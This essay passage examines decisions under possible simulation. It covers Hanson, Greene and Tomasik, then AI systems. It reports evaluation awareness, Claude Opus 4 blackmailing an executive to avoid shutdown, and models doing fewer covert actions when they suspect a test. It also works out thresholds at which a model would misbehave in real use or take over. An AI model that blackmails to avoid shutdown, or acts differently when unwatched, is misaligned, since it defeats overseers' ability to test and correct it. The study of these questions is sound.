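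The result depends heavily on the loss from waiting being close to zero. If that loss is 0.5, waiting still beats giving now under every probability, but it no longer clearly beats never giving, because its value ranges from −0.49 to +1.5. The loss has to be below 0.01 for waiting to beat never giving throughout the range. The harm to a patient who goes without treatment because the money is in a trust could easily be greater than that.

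Deferring also assumes that the successors will exist, will share Ruth's aims and will know more about this question. They may understand computers far better than she does, but if their world is a simulation, they are studying simulated computers. If the simulator is judging what Ruth does in 2026, a wise decision in 2126 comes too late. Matolcsi's unaligned AI is even less able to wait, because it loses the main offer if it investigates before committing itself.

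Ruth can also defer without waiting, by asking what a better-informed version of herself would say. DiGiovanni's own test takes this form, since he says that to justify preferring one act for its consequences, we must in some sense expect that an idealised self who could add up all of them would rank it higher. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an essay from the 2026 competition, argues that this test lets us reach the idealised self's verdict indirectly. We do something similar when we take a doctor's advice without following her reasoning. DiGiovanni replies that general principles about deferring to better-informed people don't tell us which act has the higher expected value, or why. A patient can ask the doctor or find out how her other patients fared, but Ruth can only guess what her idealised self would say, using the evidence she already has.

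If she can't hand the question over, she can avoid irreversible steps. She might give $100 a year instead of $1,000 at once, or refuse to sign anything that binds her for life. This is sensible if later evidence may change her mind and she will still be able to act then. It assumes that her future self will use the freedom well, and that delay won't do the damage she is trying to avoid. It can also be a handicap in bargaining, as it is for a driver in Chicken who keeps her steering wheel when her opponent has thrown his away. An AI that always kept its options open would have the same handicap against one that didn't.

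## Should a person or an AI system act differently because it may be simulated?

Ruth has to decide how much to save for retirement and which causes to support, even if she puts off the question of simulators. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) advises weighing every world she might be living in by its probability, which she could do without knowing which simulation she might be in. If most of the likely simulations favour the same change in her behaviour, even a small chance of being in one gives her some reason to make that change.

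### Live for today and be interesting

Hanson guesses what simulations our descendants will run by looking at the ones people make now. He expects some to be for studying history, but perhaps the vast majority to be for entertainment. In his example, someone in the future simulates a party at the turn of the millennium in order to attend it as a guest. The simulation lasts one night and includes only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the guest leaves for the city, the computer may delete the partygoers and create some pedestrians. A partygoer who knew she was in this simulation would try to keep the guest from leaving. She would have no reason to save for retirement, because she will never reach it, or to send money to Ethiopia, because the simulation doesn't include it.

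Nobody knows anything so specific, but Hanson thinks some of the lessons still apply. Simulating detail takes a lot of computing power, so many simulations will be short and will leave most people out. He concludes that Ruth should live more for today and care less about strangers far away, who may be crude programs, like extras in a film. She should also be entertaining, try to take part in pivotal events, and keep any famous people around her happy, because a visitor from the future may be playing one of them.

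The advice to live for today is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that she is simulated, and that 80% of the simulations she might be in would end before she retires. She then has an 8% chance of losing her pension because her simulation ends, so she should value it 8% less. That might justify spending a little more now, but she would still have good reason to save for retirement.

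The advice to be interesting depends much more on who is watching. Hanson lists violence and sex, as well as heroism, among the things that make a good story. He also considers descendants who play God and reward people for living well, and they would presumably object to the violence. Philosophy Now's *A Survival Guide for Living in the Simulation* discusses someone who receives an email proving that the world is simulated. If the simulator wants to see what she does with the proof, her world may end once she decides, so she should keep thinking about telling everyone without ever doing it.

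Whether to talk about simulations also depends on what the simulator wants. The paperclip maximiser in *Our Reality* would want to keep people from finding out that they are simulated, whereas a simulator who wanted entertainment would care much less. Hanson suggests that if the real history contained a certain number of people who believed in simulations, having too few believers could be as much of a problem as having too many.

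He doesn't think he is in a simulation. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he doubted that people in the future would be interested enough in us to simulate us, since people today spend very little time simulating farmers or foragers. He used the same kind of analogy to work out his advice. If Ruth can rely on it to infer what simulators like, she can also infer that few of them will simulate her.

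### Don't build simulations, and don't look for one

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, worries more that we might cause our own simulation to be switched off. As with the afterlife project, simulations inside simulations would need more and more of the original simulators' computing power, and programmers today usually terminate a program whose demands keep growing. The simulators could instead change the simulated laws of physics so that the computers needed to run these simulations don't work, or make people lose interest in building them, but then the original simulation would no longer show how history would really have gone.

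He works through the decision using the case of Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of versions of her past. To stop the simulations from multiplying, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who chooses to run it. Before she starts the program, Margaret wonders whether she is simulated herself.

| | Margaret is unsimulated | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
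| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She doesn't run it | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the program creates a million copies and they all decide as she does. If she runs it, she is almost certainly a copy, and her expected value is about −0.999998. If she doesn't, her expected value is 0. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she therefore shouldn't run it.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), Margaret should run the program if she thinks doing so is less than 50% likely to terminate her. But the more she expects to run it, the more confident she should be that she is simulated, and the more dangerous running it looks. Once she leans towards refusing, she should become more confident that she is unsimulated, and running it looks safe again. Some causal decision theorists conclude that CDT provides no stable recommendation in her case. Greene thinks that running the program is intuitively irrational,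 and that if Margaret expects to refuse for reasons her unsimulated self would share, she should believe she is unsimulated.

Greene argues that the benefits of simulating history don't justify even a small risk that our simulators, if we have any, would switch us off, because the loss of our world would far outweigh those benefits. If it would be a million times greater, a one-in-a-million risk is enough to make the expected value negative. Similarly, he says, if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, they would have needed extreme benefits to justify continuing.

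Greene applies the same reasoning to experiments that look for signs of a simulation. In 2012 physicists at the University of Washington suggested that a simulated universe might leave traces in the pattern of high-energy cosmic rays. He compares looking for these traces to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the physicists find nothing, they learn very little, because a better simulation would leave no traces. If they find something, the discovery could change history so much that the simulation is no longer useful to its makers, who may then end it, unless they designed it to study how people react to such a discovery. Philosophers can safely keep arguing about simulations, because people in the unsimulated world argue about them too.

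Suppose there is a 1% chance that we are simulated, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experiment would then reveal it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the simulators would respond by switching us off. The total risk is one in a million. With eight billion people alive, running the experiment to get a physics result would mean an expected loss of 8,000 lives.

These numbers are invented, and there are good reasons to reduce them. Simulators who want to protect their data could show the physicists an ordinary cosmic-ray spectrum, which is easier than starting again. Our simulation might also be due to end soon, in which case switching it off would be a smaller loss than destroying an unsimulated world. Greene considers the related objection that the end of a simulation is less serious because conscious life would continue elsewhere. He answers that conscious life would probably also continue elsewhere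 if an unsimulated Earth were destroyed, because the universe is so large.

Critics often tell Greene that his argument is just Pascal's wager. He replies that it relies on a specific hypothesis and finite losses, so it depends on its probabilities like any other argument about risk. That is fair, but he estimates those probabilities from the habits of present-day programmers. He also admits that simulators might reward a civilisation for discovering the truth, and programmers have no habits from which we could estimate the chance of that.

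### Does the far future matter less?

Some altruists think the far future matters overwhelmingly because so many people could live in it. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that they have overlooked their simulated copies. His example of a near-term project is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live short, painful lives, and his example of a far-future project is persuading people that it would be wrong to simulate ecosystems full of suffering animals.

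Suppose the far future of an average civilisation contains 10<sup>30</sup> times as much conscious experience as the Earth will contain over the next century or two. If a millionth of that experience takes place in simulations of planets like ours that are close to colonising space, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> simulated Earths for every unsimulated one. Everyone who replaces a lawn has copies on the simulated Earths who do the same, so insects benefit on all those Earths. But most simulations end long before anyone colonises space, so the campaign about ecosystems brings benefits only on the unsimulated Earth.

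Tomasik makes two further adjustments. Because some future minds may have extremely intense experiences, he treats influencing a unit of future experience as 10,000 times as important as influencing one today. He also divides the value of far-future projects by 1,000, because we are much less likely to influence the far future successfully. Someone might be 75% sure that a project will reduce the number of wild animals soon, but only 53% sure that a campaign will do more good than harm in a million years, and later generations may undo the campaign's effects.

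Let *T* be the first adjustment (10,000), *D* the second (1/1,000) and *F* the share of future experience that goes to simulating planets like ours (one in a million). As long as *F* isn't almost zero, the value of far-future work divided by the value of near-term work is roughly

*T* × *D* / *F* = 10,000 × 0.001 / 0.000001 = 10 million.

The simulated copies reduce the far future's advantage from a factor of 10<sup>31</sup> to a factor of 10<sup>7</sup>. Tomasik concludes that far-future work is probably still better, but by much less than its supporters assume.

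More simulations alone can't reverse this result. *F* is a fraction, so it can't be more than 1, and with his values for *T* and *D* far-future work stays at least about ten times better even if future civilisations do nothing but simulate planets like ours. Near-term work can win only if the far future is less intense or harder to influence than he assumes:

| Intensity of future experience (*T*) | Chance of influencing it, relative to the near term (*D*) | Share spent simulating planets like ours (*F*) | Far-future value ÷ near-term value |
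|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |

The last row isn't absurd. If most simulations are for research, their inhabitants probably feel about as much as we do. Someone who doubts that any campaign could affect events a million years from now might also think 1 in 100,000 is too high.

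### Should Ruth act as though she is unsimulated?

A popular reply is that we should ignore the possibility that we are in a simulation, because our actions matter most if we aren't. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's version, in which you believe you are Napoleon and know that everyone else who believes this is in a mental institution. Vassar argues that you should still act like Napoleon, because a great deal depends on you if you are right.

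Suppose Ruth can give her $1,000 either to a hospital or to a project that aims to help people in the far future. The hospital gift will do 10 units of good whether or not she is simulated. The project gift will do a million units of good in the far future, but only if she is not simulated. She knows how many simulated Ruths there are, but not which Ruth she is.

| Simulated Ruths for each unsimulated one | Chance that she is unsimulated | Expected value of the project | Expected value of the hospital |
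|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 10 |
| 99,999 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 10 |

With 1,000 copies, Ruth is 99.9% sure that she is simulated and Vassar's advice is still correct, but with a million copies it is wrong. She gets the same answer if she adds up the good that all the Ruths do. With a million copies, they do a million units of good by choosing the project and about ten million by choosing the hospital.

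The two methods can lead to different choices when she doesn't know how many copies there are. Suppose she thinks zero copies and a million copies are equally likely. If she divides her credence in each world among the Ruths who live there, she has about a 50% chance of being unsimulated. The project is then worth about 500,000 units and the hospital 10, so she should act like Napoleon. But if she adds up what all the Ruths can be expected to do, the project is worth a million units and the hospital about five million. Giving more weight to worlds with more Ruths leads to the same choice as adding up, so her decision again depends on the disputed question of how to count copies.

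Tomasik thinks she should add up the effects of all her copies' actions, because her decision determines what they all do. This is the calculator argument again, and it makes near-term work look better even if simulations are fairly unlikely. If there were only a 1% chance that simulations are common, the expected number of copies would be 100 times lower, which would raise his estimate from 10 million to about a billion, still far below 10<sup>31</sup>.

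Adding up the other Ruths' gifts makes sense only if those gifts do some good. In a simulation that contains only Ruth and a few acquaintances, the hospital has no conscious patients. If nine simulations in ten are like this, she needs about ten times as many copies before the hospital is the better choice. Some people also doubt that helping the same patient in a million nearly identical simulations is a million times as good as helping her once. Tomasik answers that in an infinite universe every possible experience probably happens somewhere already, so if duplicates didn't count, nothing we did would matter. He is more troubled by a problem with his own example of reducing insect numbers. If people reduce the number of insects in a simulation, it takes less computing power to run, and the simulators may use the freed computing power to run more simulations with insects in them.

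In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi applies his argument about AIs to people and concludes that we too are probably simulated. He discusses the advice to act as though we aren't, which he calls an exact inverse of Pascal's wager because God almost certainly exists but the stakes are much higher if he doesn't. He doesn't quite accept this advice, because the simulators' universe may be so much larger than ours that even a tiny share of it could be worth more than everything we could reach if our world were unsimulated.

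But he has no idea how to earn that share. If we are in the kind of simulation he proposes, the simulators are testing the AI and may expect nothing from us. His best guess is that they value ordinary morality, perhaps with some extra kindness towards young AIs, whose descendants might be running the simulation. He already thought we owed AIs some kindness, so he tentatively concludes that believing in simulators shouldn't really change what we do. He finds it "a little suspicious" that the existence of gods should make so little difference. He occasionally tries praying, though he doesn't expect an answer, because he thinks it would be embarrassing if the simulators had been willing to reply and people like him had never asked.

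It is less suspicious if nobody knows what the simulators want. Tomasik's argument avoids this problem because it relies on how many copies there are and how long they last, not on what anyone wants from them. It is also the only argument here whose advice could redirect large sums of money.

### AI systems that really are being tested

An AI system has better reason than Ruth to suspect that its surroundings are fake, because developers routinely test models in invented situations. These tests simulate the model's surroundings and not the model itself, but the model faces a similar question about whether its actions have the effects they seem to have.

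AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

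A model's belief about whether its situation is real may affect what it does. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let models read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that the model was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible, Kyle, was having an affair. When researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because whatever led the model to one conclusion might also have affected its conduct.

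Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found more direct evidence in September 2025. They trained models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert actions such as secretly withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. So the fall may overstate how much the training improved the model's behaviour in real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month, reported a similar experiment. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

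It may seem reassuring that models behave better when they think someone is testing them, since a model that always suspected a test would always behave. But this depends on how well it can recognise one. Suppose a model gains 1 by misbehaving in real use and loses 10 by misbehaving in a test. By the threshold rule, it should misbehave only if it thinks the chance of a test is below 1/11. Tests and real uses are equally common, and the model classifies each correctly with the same probability:

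| Accuracy | Chance of a test when it seems real | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

A small improvement in how accurately a model tells tests from real use can turn it from one that never misbehaves into one that nearly always does in real use, while its testers see it misbehave in only one test in 20. No study has shown that current models calculate like this, but a developer who relied on a model's uncertainty about whether it was being tested would need to know how accurately it could tell.

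*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model behaves well. It cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and the difference only showed when the coin was placed somewhere else. A language model might likewise follow instructions only because it expects a reward.

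To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its rewards. The usual method is to train it on invented documents that present a claim as fact. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives examples of such claims, including that nobody monitors the model in a certain setting. It also suggests an easier method, writing the first part of the model's reasoning. For instance, the reasoning might begin with the model recalling that the company's leaders prefer single quotation marks but the automatic grader gives higher scores for double ones. The marks the model then uses are evidence about whether it is trying to please the leaders or the grader.

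The example shows why suspecting a tester is so different from suspecting a distant simulator. A model that believes this grader is judging it knows which quotation marks to use. If it believed only that some unknown being might be judging its punctuation, it would have no reason to prefer either kind. Developers are also known to exist, and they publish descriptions of the conduct they want and reward it in training. A model may have read about earlier tests and can estimate how common they are. Ruth has no such evidence about a simulator, and neither does an AI that wonders whether its developers and their entire world are simulated.

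### Would a superintelligence cooperate just in case?

Chowdhury (2025), in *Why ASIs Might Self-Align*, argues that cooperating with people is the safe choice for a superintelligence, because unknown simulators may be testing it. On this argument, any civilisation able to build a superintelligence would first run many simulations to check that it was safe, so a superintelligence should think it more likely that it is in one of these tests than in the unsimulated world. If it turned on people during a test, the simulators would delete it. Mental Maths Mentor (2026) summarised the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A Neglected Alignment Strategy* and asked readers to find its weakest step.

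One advantage of the proposal over many stories about simulators is that its simulators have a clear motive. A developer that could test a dangerous machine in a sealed world would probably want to, and would have good reason to delete a machine that failed.

Chowdhury's claim that cooperation is the best choice whether or not the AI is in a test assumes that an unsimulated superintelligence would gain nothing by turning on people. But the AIs that worry people most are the ones that would win such a conflict. In Nelson's example, the AI gave up only a thousandth of what it wanted by showing restraint, so a small chance of being in a simulation was enough. If living peacefully with humans is worth only a tenth as much to the AI as taking over, and being deleted is worth nothing, it should cooperate only if it is more than 90% sure that it is in a test.

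Chowdhury avoids this by treating deletion as infinitely bad, so that any chance of a test justifies cooperating. But then any chance of a simulator who deletes cooperative AIs would also justify attacking. He admits that the simulators might be selecting for raw capability instead of good behaviour, and calls this the weakest link in his argument. Even simulators testing for obedience may want an AI that obeys them rather than the simulated humans. An unaligned AI using simulations to test its successors, for example, might delete any that spared the humans.

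He also argues that having several superintelligences would make cooperation more likely. An AI that invited another to join a rebellion couldn't be sure the other wasn't a spy for the simulators. If each of 100 AIs has an independent 1% chance of being a spy, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is. This gives an AI a good reason not to recruit many accomplices, but it doesn't deter an AI that can act alone.

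Another problem, which Chowdhury concedes, is that an AI may become more confident that it isn't in a simulation if it investigates for centuries and finds no sign of one. Matolcsi deals with this by offering a reward only to AIs that bind themselves early. Chowdhury instead suggests that the question may be impossible to settle. Chowdhury also suggests that an AI may come to value cooperation for its own sake, in which case its fear of simulators would no longer be what protects people.

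Chowdhury predicts that, by 2027, advanced models will flag more than 15% of their own high-stakes outputs as possibly misaligned without being asked, and that more capable models will betray one another less often in experiments. He says he would be refuted if deception grew without more of this self-reporting. But a model might also report its own faults because its developers trained it to. To support his explanation, researchers would have to show that a model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about simulators, as Apollo and OpenAI showed for beliefs about tests.

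*A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes engineering AIs to believe that they are in a simulation, and that its creator will end it if AIs do people serious harm. This belief would leave less to the AI's own reasoning. The paper compares AIs to people with psychopathic traits, who often behave well only while someone is watching. It cites research in which such people behaved much less antisocially if they believed in an all-seeing God. Its hypothesis, still to be tested, is that a belief in simulators would have the same effect on machines.

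The paper's main criticism of existing training methods is that models may behave well only while they think someone is watching. But a model with this belief would still be behaving well because it thought it was being watched, even if it thought so all the time. If it later read the paper, it would learn that engineers had made up the watcher.
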